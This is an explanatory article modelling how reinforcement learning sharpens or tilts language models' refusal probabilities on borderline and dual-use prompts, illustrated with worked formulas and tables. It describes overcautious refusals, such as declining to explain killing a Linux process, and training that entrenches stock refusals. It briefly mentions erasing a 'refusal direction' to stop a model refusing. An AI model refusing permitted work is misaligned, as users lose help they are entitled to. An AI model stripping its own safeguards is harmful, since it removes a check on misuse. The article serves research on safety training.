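# How reinforcement learning changes refusals of borderline requests by concentrating probability on likely outputs

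## Refusal as a probability, and the prediction about training

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to do what the user asked, often in a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, but many requests fit neither description well. *Dual-use* requests, commonly about virology or computer security, have legitimate purposes, but a detailed enough answer could help someone do damage. A model may refuse such a request on one occasion and answer it on the next, even when the wording is identical.

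Reinforcement learning, a late stage in the training of most chat models, can change how often a model refuses a given request. It tends to make a model's likely outputs more likely and its unlikely outputs rarer. If that holds for refusals, the effect of training on how often a model refuses a request should depend on how often it refused that request before.

### One prompt, many responses

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token (*greedy decoding*), and raising the temperature gives less likely tokens a greater chance of being picked. Early tokens affect all the later ones, so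 a response that begins with an apology usually ends up being a different kind of response from one that begins with "Sure".

Suppose someone asks a model how a lock pick opens an ordinary door lock, which is a mild dual-use request. Sampled ten times, the model explains the mechanism six times and declines four times. Its *refusal probability* on this prompt, the share of independently sampled responses that refuse, is about 0.4. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15. Since 0.4 is below one half, the model *leans* toward answering, and since it is well away from both 0 and 1, the prompt is *borderline* for this model.

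"Borderline" here describes how the model behaves, not how dangerous the request is. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts 141 biology prompts into benign, borderline and dual-use by biological risk, so a model could refuse every prompt in the borderline tier every time.

Real models do vary in this way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models, twenty times each at various temperatures, and found that between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, did not get the same verdict every time. The verdicts included "partial" as well as "refuse" and "comply", so some of those changes are from a refusal to a partial answer. Partial answers are hard to classify when a count allows only refusal or compliance. Some developers now aim for them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals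 to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trains models to give the safe part of an answer and leave out the dangerous detail.

In an example from the same paper, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for identical technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the one written in dry engineering language and refused the one whose phrasing hinted a little more at bad intent. Each prompt has its own refusal probability, so the example does not show chance at work on a single prompt. Models like o3 write a *chain of thought*, which is working text that comes before the response the user sees. The refusal came from this text, which contained a review of the content policy and ended with the conclusion that a refusal was required. The chain of thought is itself a random draw, so on a borderline prompt one chain may end in a decision to answer and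 the next in a decision to refuse.

### How reinforcement learning moves the probabilities

A chat model starts out as a network trained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text (*pretraining*). Developers then train it on example conversations so that it follows instructions (*instruction tuning*), and after that comes reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, sets out the procedure at length. Its core is a loop:

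1. The model receives a prompt and samples one or more responses.
2. A scorer gives each response a number, the *reward*. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences, or a program that checks whether, say, a mathematical answer is correct.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with good scores become more probable and responses with bad scores less so.
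4. The adjusted model samples again, usually on new prompts.

Whether a score counts as good depends on the algorithm. Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a *group* of responses to the same prompt and compares them. Each response gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. GRPO gives all the tokens of a response the same advantage, so an apology and the reasoning that led to it become more or less likely together.

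Suppose the scorer gives 1 to each of the six answers to the lock-pick question and 0 to each of the four refusals. The average score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each answer therefore gets an advantage of +0.82 and each refusal gets −1.22, so training makes the model more likely to answer.

The model's lean does not cause that push, though. If the model had answered only two times in ten, the same scorer would have produced advantages of +2.0 for the answers and −0.5 for the refusals, and training would still have pushed toward answering. This is a *reward tilt*, meaning that the reward is higher for one side than the other. If the scorer instead gives all ten responses the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group does not push the model toward answering or refusing, whatever its lean. A lean becomes stronger only if something in the training favours the more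 common behaviour because it is more common.

Most training runs also include a *KL penalty* (after Kullback and Leibler) for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a fixed reference model, often the instruction-tuned model that training began from. The penalty is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. Suppose refusing and answering are the only two outputs, and the reference model refuses 40% of the time. The penalty for moving to 95% answers, already the more likely output, is 0.48 bits. The penalty for moving to 95% refusals is about twice as large, at 1.01 bits.

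### Entropy

*Entropy* is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, and the one that papers on this kind of training mostly report. If a model refuses with probability p and answers with probability 1 − p, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, the 40/60 split for the lock-pick question has 0.97 bits, and a 95/5 split has 0.29 bits.

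Entropy tends to fall during reinforcement learning, sometimes fast. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that empirical studies of GRPO-style training consistently report this rapid fall, called *entropy collapse*. Part of the background is that the standard objective is to maximise average reward, and it does not reward variety. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, a model can maximise average reward while placing most of its probability on a single output.

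A fall in entropy does not by itself show whether a model refuses more or less often. The formula gives 0.29 bits whether the model refuses 95% of the time or answers 95% of the time. Researchers also normally measure entropy token by token across the whole response, so a model that used to decline in ten different phrasings and now declines in one has lost entropy without refusing any more often. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning tasks, where the overall figure does not distinguish between a model that makes fewer errors, one that repeats itself less, and one that has lost some of its good solutions. To find out how training changed the refusal rate on a borderline prompt, researchers have to sample responses to that prompt many times before and after training.

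### The prediction

Researchers call a change that makes likely outputs likelier at the expense of unlikely ones *sharpening*. Let the *starting model* be the model as it stands just before the reinforcement learning in question. If that training sharpens the choice between refusing and answering, then:

- requests that the starting model usually refuses, it will come to refuse more firmly;
- borderline requests on which it leans toward answering will tip into compliance, so that the lock-pick question, answered six times in ten before training, gets an answer nine or ten times in ten afterwards.

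The closest published wording is probably in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that training with one method, which rewards a model when its answers agree with each other, reinforces whichever behaviour dominates, refusal or compliance.

The prediction applies to a model's most likely behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is safe or correct. Work on sharpening in mathematics starts from the hope that the responses a model is most certain of are also its best ones. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) builds its theory on that idea and reports some support for it on reasoning tasks. There is less reason for that hope with refusals. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, an everyday command for stopping a program,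 apparently because of the verb. If a model mistakenly refuses that question seven times in ten, sharpening would make it refuse nearly every time.

If a model answers more borderline prompts after training, that fits the second half of the prediction, but it is equally consistent with a reward that favors answering. The two explanations differ on prompts the model mostly refused before training. Sharpening should raise the refusal probability on those prompts, whereas a reward that favors answering should lower it on all borderline prompts.

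Developers often summarise refusals as one average rate, which can hide this change. Suppose a test set has 200 prompts, half with a refusal probability of 0.7 and half with 0.3, and training moves these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05. The average refusal rate is 50% both before and after training, although the probability for every prompt has moved by 25 percentage points. A user who sends a prompt from the first half five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer before training and a 23% chance after it. For a user who sends a prompt from the second half once, the chance of a refusal falls from 30% to 5%.

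Testing with greedy decoding also hides the change. In the simple case with two outcomes, refusal and compliance, sharpening doesn't change which is more likely, so a temperature-zero test gives the same result before and after training. This is only approximate, because real responses involve more than one draw, but a single greedy run is still a poor way to measure the change.

### Two meanings of "base model"

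Researchers often state claims of this kind in terms of the "base model", as in "if the base model is safe, training makes it safer". For the prediction, the phrase must mean the starting model, whatever model the sharpening begins from. Huang and colleagues use it this way, and explicitly allow that the model may already have had instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Khattar and colleagues apply it to instruction-tuned chat models. Elsewhere, "base model" means a *pretrained-only model*, one trained only to continue text.

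There has been some confusion about whether pretrained-only models refuse anything. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that they do not. Their main result was that erasing a "refusal direction" from a chat model's internal activations stopped it from refusing, while adding the direction made it refuse even harmless requests. They computed this direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They also found the direction in four pretrained-only models, where it was strong on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones. They concluded that safety training uses an existing feature instead of creating a new one.

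The part about the feature has held up better than the part about behaviour. Later in 2024, in *base llms refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three pretrained-only models. The models refused 48% of the time on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat versions. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests even though its training data predates ChatGPT and so could not have included ChatGPT transcripts, although it often refused by claiming not to understand or not to be able to help. Readers of the post objected that the other two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, were hardly "pure" next-word predictors, because their developers heavily filter or supplement the pretraining data. That seems a fair point, but it doesn't apply to the LLaMA 1 result.

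Developers can also deliberately build safety behaviour into a model during pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding regular safety reflections at this stage cut the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response from 9.89% to 2.92%, before any fine-tuning.

The probability of refusal depends on the exact text a model receives as well as on the model itself. According to the discussion under the post by Kissane and colleagues, Pythia, an older model that had only been pretrained, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer format and all of them when the prompt opened with a description of a polite AI assistant.

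A pretrained-only model can lean toward refusing or complying, but the chat model built on it may lean differently. Suppose the pretrained-only version refuses a request 45% of the time and the instruction-tuned version refuses it 90% of the time. If reinforcement learning starts from the instruction-tuned version, sharpening should make refusal more likely. A reader who took "base model" to mean the pretrained-only version would predict the opposite.

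## The prediction worked out with numbers

Take a prompt for which only two things can happen: the model refuses, with probability p, or it answers, with probability 1 − p. To sharpen this choice, raise both probabilities to the same power a, where a is greater than 1, and rescale them so that they add up to one again. The new refusal probability is

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, apply the same operation to a language model's whole distribution over responses and call the result the *power distribution*. The two-outcome case is the simplest example. They sampled from the power distribution without any further training and got mathematics scores close to those of a model trained with GRPO. This is one reason to treat the power distribution as a rough model of what reinforcement learning does.

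The formula is easier to work with in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the refusal probability divided by the answering probability. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive when refusing is more likely and negative when answering is more likely. Sharpening a two-way choice multiplies its log-odds by a, because dividing p′ by 1 − p′ cancels their shared denominator and leaves (p / (1 − p))ᵃ. The figures in this table are calculated from the formula, not measured from any model.

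| Refusal probability before | Log-odds before | Refusal probability after, a = 2 | Refusal probability after, a = 3 | Log-odds after, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 6.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.31 | 0.23 | −1.22 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.012 | 0.001 | −6.59 |

A prompt at exactly 0.5 stays there, and every other prompt moves away from 0.5. With a = 3, a prompt that the model answered one time in ten now gets an answer about one time in 730. The prompt at 0.6 is still fairly borderline.

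A realistic value of a is hard to determine. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's output, to train models to imitate a power distribution with an exponent of 4. They then estimated how much the models had sharpened. If training has sharpened a model, a plot of its new log-probabilities for the next token against the old ones should be a straight line with slope a. The slopes were between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on one training setting, and 1.14 for a more ordinary distillation method. These results apply only loosely to reinforcement learning, because they come from distillation and describe single tokens, but they suggest that a = 3 is rather high. With a = 1.2, a refusal probability of 0.6 would rise only to 0.62.

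### Adding a reward tilt

In log-odds, a reward tilt adds a constant b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

A positive b pushes toward refusing and a negative b toward answering. If a = 1, there is no sharpening, and the log-odds of refusal shift by the same amount for every prompt. If b = 0, there is only sharpening, which moves refusal probabilities away from 0.5.

With both at work, the dividing line moves. A prompt stays where it is when its new log-odds equal its old ones, which happens at −b / (a − 1). This is the *tipping point*. Above it, training pushes a prompt toward refusal, and below it toward an answer. The distance from the tipping point, in log-odds, grows by a factor of a. (The formula with b in it and the tipping point are simple algebra for the purpose of illustration, and so is the example that follows.)

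When a = 3 and b = −2, the reward favors answering, and the tipping point is at log-odds of 1, which is a refusal probability of 73%. If the model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, just below the tipping point, the refusal rate drops to 63%, then to 41% and 4% if the same change happens twice more. If it refuses a prompt 80% of the time, just above the tipping point, the rate rises to 90%, then to 99% if the change happens again.

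Even when sharpening is happening, prompts that the model starts out refusing between 50% and 73% of the time move toward being answered, although the model leans toward refusing them. A few such prompts therefore do not refute sharpening. A group of prompts with higher starting refusal rates that moved toward refusal would support it.

There may be no group of prompts that moves toward refusal. The tipping point has a − 1 in its denominator, so weak sharpening moves it far from even odds. With the same tilt of −2 but a = 1.2, the tipping point is at log-odds of 10, a refusal probability of 99.995%. Almost every borderline prompt would then move toward an answer, and the results would look the same as if the reward simply favored answering.

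### Sharpening decisions and sharpening texts

The calculations so far treat "refuse" as one outcome, but a model produces texts, and many different texts count as refusals or as answers. The prediction depends heavily on whether training sharpens the distribution over decisions or over texts.

Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, using three wordings with a probability of 10% each. It answers the other 70% of the time, using seventy texts with a probability of 1% each. Let a = 2.

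- Sharpening the decision squares the totals. That gives 0.3² = 0.09 for refusing and 0.7² = 0.49 for answering, so the refusal probability falls to 0.09 / 0.58, or 16%.
- Sharpening the texts squares each text's probability first and adds them up afterwards. That gives 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 for refusing and 70 × 0.01² = 0.007 for answering, so the refusal probability rises to 0.03 / 0.037, or 81%.

The answers together are more likely than the refusals together, but each refusal is ten times as likely as any single answer. Squaring the probabilities therefore increases the refusals' share of the total.

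Karan and Du make the same point with an even smaller example, to warn against confusing the power distribution with a low sampling temperature. Each response is two tokens long and starts with either A or B. A leads to a single response with probability 0.40, and B leads to two responses with probability 0.25 each. These probabilities add up to 0.9, but that doesn't affect the comparison. With an exponent of 2, sharpening whole responses favors A, 0.160 to 0.125, while sharpening the choice of first token, as a low temperature does, favors B, 0.250 to 0.160.

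Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove a general formula for this gap. They compare two possible next tokens, so their result applies to refusals when the next token determines whether the response refuses. The odds of refusal after sharpening texts equal the odds after sharpening the decision, times exp((a − 1) × (Hₐ of answers − Hₐ of refusals)). Hₐ is the Rényi entropy of order a, a generalization of ordinary entropy that measures how spread out the texts on each side are. For n equally likely texts, it is log n. In the invented case, the factor is 70/3, or about 23, which accounts for the whole difference between 16% and 81%.

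In log-odds, the factor becomes a constant added to a × old log-odds, so it acts as a tilt, like b. Sharpening texts therefore has the same effect as sharpening the decision and adding a tilt toward the side with less varied texts, even without a reward for refusing. The tipping point is the refusal probability at which a single refusal and a single answer are equally likely, which here is 3/73, or about 4%. A model that answers this prompt 95% of the time refuses 5% of the time, so text sharpening would still push it toward refusal.

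*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how fast this happens. The paper splits responses into correct and incorrect ones. As the exponent increases, the share of correct responses, P, changes at a rate of P(1 − P) times the gap between the two groups' average log-probabilities. Nothing in the proof depends on correctness, so P can equally be the share of refusals. P(1 − P) is largest at 50%, so for a given gap, the share of refusals changes fastest on borderline prompts.

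The gap changes as the exponent grows, and can change sign, so moderate sharpening can raise the refusal probability for a prompt while extreme sharpening of the same model lowers it. At very high exponents, only the most likely refusal and the most likely answer matter. Suppose one of the answers in the invented case had a probability of 12%, with 58 others at 1% each. The refusal probability would rise from 30% to 60% at a = 2 and peak near 63% at a = 3. It would then fall to 33% at a = 10 and 7% at a = 20, as the 12% answer overtook the three refusals.

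### Stock refusals and varied answers

Real chat models have come close to the exaggerated case of three fixed refusals and seventy different answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified how they declined. GPT-4o gave 144 refusals without a reason, and 72% of these were the same one-sentence apology saying that it can't assist with the request. Two Llama 3.1 models had similar templates. These are refusals of different prompts rather than repeated samples from one, but a model that declines so many requests in the same words very likely puts a lot of probability on those words each time. An explanation of how a lock works, by contrast, can be worded and organized in many ways.

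More direct evidence comes from *Safety Instincts*, in which Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the average entropy per token in responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts, prompts that try to trick a model into complying. In all four models they tested, safe refusals had lower entropy than harmful answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.48 for refusals and 1.16 for harmful answers. They then used low entropy as the only reward, with no labels for what was safe, and this model's rate of resisting jailbreaks rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. That fits text sharpening, but sharpening the model's decisions would also have raised the rate, because the model already resisted most attacks.

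The effect is far larger than in the invented case because refusals are much shorter than answers. Suppose a refusal has 15 tokens and an answer 300. At the Llama average entropies, assuming they are in natural-log units, a typical refusal has a log-probability of around −7 and a typical answer around −350. With a gap of that size, an exponent of just 1.02 in the formula from Xiao and colleagues multiplies the odds of refusing by roughly 900. A prompt that the model used to refuse 1% of the time would end up being refused about 90% of the time. This is a rough estimate with assumed lengths, but no reasonable change to the lengths would keep answers from losing probability to refusals.

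Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't make chat models refuse nearly everything, so it can't literally be doing this. Something close to this does happen when the reward is a response's raw probability. He, Zuo and colleagues tried that reward on mathematics problems with a small model, and its responses became overly brief (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, 2026).

The caricature of a short, fixed refusal also fits recent models less well. Li and colleagues found fixed templates in the older models in their set, while newer ones mostly explain why the request is wrong, in more varied language. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Across all the models, 39% of refusals also included a safe alternative. When refusals are longer and more varied, each one is less probable, so the tilt toward refusing should shrink. Models that reason before they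 respond may also generate hundreds of tokens of reasoning before a refusal, which narrows the difference in length between refusing and complying.

### The formal definition

This use of the word "sharpening" comes from Huang and colleagues, who define it for whole responses, so in the terms above it means sharpening texts. They call a process sharpening if it tilts the model toward responses with a higher *self-reward*, which can be any score of the model's certainty that comes from the model itself. Their theory uses the simplest such score, the log-probability that the starting model gives to the complete response.

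A model is *(ε, δ)-sharpened* if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the starting model's most likely response, or on the tied responses combined if there is a tie. In the invented case, the three refusals tie for most likely, so a model sharpened with δ = 0.05 would refuse that prompt at least 95% of the time, although the starting model answered it 70% of the time. The definition therefore matches the prediction about leans only when the side with the higher total probability also contains the most likely single response.

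The definition describes an end state, and the exponent a measures how far training has gone toward it. Huang and colleagues connect the two through the KL penalty, which penalises moving away from the starting model. If training maximises the self-reward minus β times this penalty, the best possible model raises each response's old probability to the power a = 1 + 1/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A β of 1 gives a = 2, a β of 0.5 gives a = 3, and the model approaches full sharpening as β approaches zero.

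The same reasoning gives a value for the tilt. Tomihari and Sato restate the standard result that, for any reward r, the best model multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If there are two outcomes and the reward is the log-probability of the decision plus a bonus c for answering, then a = 1 + 1/β and b = −c/β, which puts the tipping point at log-odds of c. The tipping point does not depend on the penalty weight β, so in this simple setting a weaker penalty makes prompts move further but does not change which way they move. The earlier example, with a = 3 and b = −2, corresponds to β = 0.5 and a bonus of 1.

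### Rewards that a model generates for itself

Few training runs use log-probability as the reward, but He and colleagues extend the argument to a family of rewards computed from the model's own outputs, without correct answers or human labels. Some reward certainty, for example through low entropy. Others reward agreement, usually by sampling several responses, finding the most common final answer and giving a reward of 1 to each response with that answer. He and colleagues show that most of these rewards can be written as a cross-entropy (a measure of mismatch) between the model's distribution and a reference distribution. Certainty rewards mostly compute it token by token, while agreement rewards compute it over final answers. For refusals, this is close to the distinction between sharpening texts and sharpening decisions.

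They work out the majority-vote case fully. If the vote is held fixed and the KL-penalised objective is solved exactly, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which adds 1/β to its log-odds. This is a reward tilt toward whichever answer the model already favours. They prove that the majority's share converges to 100%, assuming that the majority never changes and that every update makes some progress. With β = 1, a prompt at 60% refusals goes to 80%, and one at 40% goes to 20%. The dividing line is at 50%, as with the exponent, but the step in log-odds is the same size however strongly the model leans.

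This works only if the majority is taken over the model's own samples, since a reward based on the majority view of human annotators is an ordinary tilt. The vote is also noisy when the model refuses close to half the time. In groups of eight samples, the default in these experiments, a model that refuses 60% of the time produces a majority of refusals in 59% of groups, a tie in 23% and a majority of answers in 17%.

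If voting counts all answers as one side, it does not favor stock phrases the way text sharpening does, because each response on the winning side keeps its original probability relative to the others. In the invented case, all seventy answers would end up with a probability of 1/70 each. If the vote instead compared the content of the answers, it could split among the seventy, and a stock refusal could then win with far less than half of the total. He and colleagues found that a small share can win in mathematics. On four problems, with 1,024 samples each, the most common answer rose from between 7% and 15% of the samples to at least 98.5% after 50 training steps.

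If a certainty reward is the average log-probability per token, it no longer penalizes longer answers, but it still favors refusals because their wording is more predictable. With the Llama entropies from Shen and colleagues, the reward would be about 0.68 higher for a refusal on average. At β = 1, that would raise a prompt's refusal rate from 30% to about 46%. The shift hardly depends on how often the model refused the prompt before, so the reward may act more like a constant push toward refusing than like a sharpening of the model's decision.

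He and colleagues conclude that all rewards in the family sharpen the model's initial distribution. Their full proof covers only majority voting. They sketch an argument for most of the others and say that one, which rewards distance from a uniform distribution, needs separate treatment. They also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. On 22 problems, the model's greedy answer stayed correct or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. On the other three, the greedy answer switched between correct and wrong. In two of those three, it was wrong at first, but the sampled response with the highest reward was usually correct, and training moved the model toward that response.

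## When training produces the concentration and when it does not

Most reinforcement learning uses a reward from outside the model, such as a check on whether an answer is correct. Unlike a reward for agreement or certainty, this kind of reward does not inherently favor the model's more common behavior. Whether it strengthens an existing tendency depends on which outcomes receive the reward.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a useful equation for this. They reduce the model to a choice among a few outcomes. Each outcome has an adjustable score, its *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The advantage a of an outcome is its reward minus the model's current average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If training climbs the average reward in very small steps, then for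 any two outcomes i and j

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The probabilities appear on the right side because the model samples common outcomes more often, so training adjusts them more often. If i is refusing and j is answering, the left side is the rate at which the log-odds of refusal change. The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so the rates are meaningful only relative to each other.

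### Refusing and answering score the same

Suppose the scorer gives 1 to every response, and every response is either a refusal or an answer. Equal rewards within a group don't push the model toward either one, so if it refuses a prompt 70% of the time, it will still refuse it 70% of the time however long training lasts.

Sinha and colleagues write that collapse occurs even when outcomes earn equal rewards, because the more likely outcome gets the larger update. Their equation supports this only if some other outcome scores worse. If all outcomes score the same, each one's advantage is zero, and multiplying it by the outcome's probability gives no update.

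A noisy scorer that gives ones and zeros for reasons unrelated to refusing still produces nonzero advantages within a group, although they cancel out on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares the result to genetic drift. The probabilities wander at random, moving less when groups are larger and hardly at all near 0 and 1. In the standard genetic model of drift, a gene variant carried by 70% of a population has a 70% chance of eventually taking over and otherwise dies out. If refusals behaved the same way, prompts that start with a 70% refusal rate would scatter toward 0% and 100% while their average stayed near 70%. Entropy would fall even though training did not systematically strengthen the lean toward refusing.

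### Both beat a third outcome

A model can also produce malformed responses, such as text that breaks off or fails a format check. For example, it might refuse with probability 0.5, answer with probability 0.3 and produce malformed text with probability 0.2. Refusals and answers each receive a reward of 1, and malformed text receives 0.

The average reward is 0.8, so refusals and answers both have an advantage of 0.2 and malformed responses have −0.8. The logarithm of the ratio of refusals to answers changes at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so refusals become more likely relative to answers even though both get the same reward. The logarithm of the ratio of refusals to malformed responses grows much faster, at a rate of 0.26. Training mostly removes malformed text, and refusals gain more than a proportional share of the probability this frees up.

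Under the equation, when malformed responses have fallen to 1%, the model refuses 78% of the time and answers 21%. Refusals have then risen from 62.5% to 79% of well-formed responses. That share reaches 90% when malformed responses have fallen to 0.1%, which takes about nine times as long as reaching 1%. The advantage of a well-formed response equals the share of malformed ones, so training shifts the probabilities more slowly as malformed responses become rarer.

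Sinha and colleagues show this concentration in a small grid world with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but then converged almost entirely on the end point with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. Rad and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO in an idealized setting. When several ways of solving a problem are equally correct, training in this setting concentrates probability on the one that was most likely at the start.

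This sharpening comes from an ordinary reward. Its effect depends on whether the calculation gives a logit to each decision, to answer or refuse, or to each individual text. If each text has its own logit, the most likely text gains the most probability, and that text can be a stock refusal even when answers are more likely in total.

### Only answering earns a reward

Finally, suppose that answers score 1, refusals score 0, and there is no third outcome. With refusal probability p, the average reward is 1 − p. A refusal has an advantage of −(1 − p) and an answer has an advantage of p, so the log-odds of refusal change at a rate of

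−p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = −2p(1 − p)

The rate is negative at every p between 0 and 1, so every prompt moves toward being answered. The log-odds fall at a rate of 0.5 at p = 0.5, but only 0.0198 at p = 0.99. The second rate is about 25 times slower because a model that almost always refuses rarely produces the answer that would earn the reward.

GRPO narrows this gap by dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)). The rate becomes −2√(p(1 − p)), which is only about 5 times smaller in magnitude at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. The probability itself still changes much more slowly at 0.99, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is close to 1. In the formula Rad and colleagues derive, the probability changes in proportion to (p(1 − p))^1.5, which is about 127 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5.

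The following table compares these two cases with pure sharpening. All the figures come from the formulas. Each reward column shows the results after just enough training to lower a prompt's refusal rate from 60% to 10%.

| Refusals before | After a reward for answering, plain updates | After a reward for answering, GRPO rescaling | After sharpening with an exponent of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 99.99% |
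| 95% | 86% | 73% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 40% | 40% | 98.8% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 69% |
| 40% | 8% | 7% | 31% |

In the two reward columns, the model starts answering borderline prompts, while its firmest refusals hardly change. The reward made answering more likely on every prompt, and the firm refusals survived only because the increase was small for them. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows could easily mistake this for sharpening, because the model still refuses what it firmly refused before and now answers what it already leaned toward answering.

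With more training, the firm refusals would disappear too. The equations also treat each prompt as having its own logits. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on borderline prompts may affect firm refusals sooner than the table suggests.

### Unanimous groups

The calculation for GRPO assumes access to the exact average reward for each prompt. In practice, GRPO estimates this average from a small group of responses, and a group of only refusals has no differences to learn from.

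If the model refuses a prompt 99% of the time, the chance that sixteen independent responses are all refusals is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%. That chance falls to 19% if the model refuses 90% of the time, and to 0.03% if it refuses 60% of the time. Smaller groups are more likely to be all refusals. With eight responses and a 99% refusal rate, the chance is 92%.

A single answer among fifteen refusals has a large effect, because it gets an advantage of 3.87 while each refusal gets −0.26. But this does not make up for the groups with no answers. Averaged over groups of sixteen, the log-odds of refusal fall about 13 times slower when the probability of refusal is 0.99 than when it is 0.5, instead of 5 times slower. Group size therefore influences which refusals remain when training rewards answering.

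The limiting case is a prompt the model never answers. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that in theory a success probability of zero stays at zero during training. In his experiment on school mathematics, the success rate hardly changed on questions the model never solved before training.

### A test that separates the accounts

On prompts that the starting model usually refuses, refusals should rise if training only sharpens the distribution and fall if it rewards answering. This difference is clearest for prompts with a starting refusal rate between 60% and 90%. In the table, a prompt that starts at 90% goes to 98.8% with sharpening alone and to 40% with a reward for answering, a gap large enough to detect with twenty samples. For a prompt that starts at 99%, the predicted rates are 99.99% and 98.8%, too close to tell apart with twenty samples.

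A rise in refusals in this band is not enough to show sharpening, because a reward for refusing would also cause one. On prompts that the model refuses 10% to 40% of the time, sharpening the decision should reduce refusals, while a reward for refusing should increase them. Sharpening over individual texts makes this comparison less clear, because it can favor stock refusals in both bands.

A fall in refusal rates in the upper band is also inconclusive, because a reward for answering moves the tipping point above 50%. If refusal rates fall for prompts that started near 60% but rise for those that started near 90%, both concentration and the reward for answering are probably affecting refusals.

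When researchers choose prompts by their refusal rate in a small sample, some can enter the band by luck. Their refusal rates would then appear to drop when the prompts are sampled again, even without training. For example, a prompt with a true refusal probability of 50% has a 38% chance of producing six to nine refusals in ten samples. Researchers can avoid this error by selecting prompts with one set of samples and measuring the starting rate with another.

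### What drives entropy collapse

Experiments on entropy collapse mostly use mathematics, where there is no refusal decision to observe, but they show which parts of the update concentrate probability. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5-Math family with GRPO, without a KL penalty. Its entropy per token was about 0.37 before training. They then varied one thing at a time:

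| Training run | Entropy per token at the end |
|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch of responses | 0.118 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 |
| Only tokens with zero or positive advantage | 0.015 |
| Only tokens with zero or negative advantage | 0.884 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 |
| One update per batch, 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000 | 0.024 |

The concentration comes mainly from tokens with positive advantages. A model mostly samples tokens that were already likely, so reinforcing its samples mostly makes likely tokens likelier, and penalizing its samples takes probability away from those tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) refines this into four cases. Entropy falls when training rewards a likely token or penalizes an unlikely one, and it rises when training rewards an unlikely token or penalizes a likely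 one.

A reward for answering can raise the entropy of the model's choice between refusing and answering. If the model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, the entropy starts at 0.47 bits, rises to 1 bit as the refusal rate falls to 50%, and returns to 0.47 bits when the rate reaches 10%. Sharpening would instead make refusal even more likely on this prompt, so the entropy would fall from the start.

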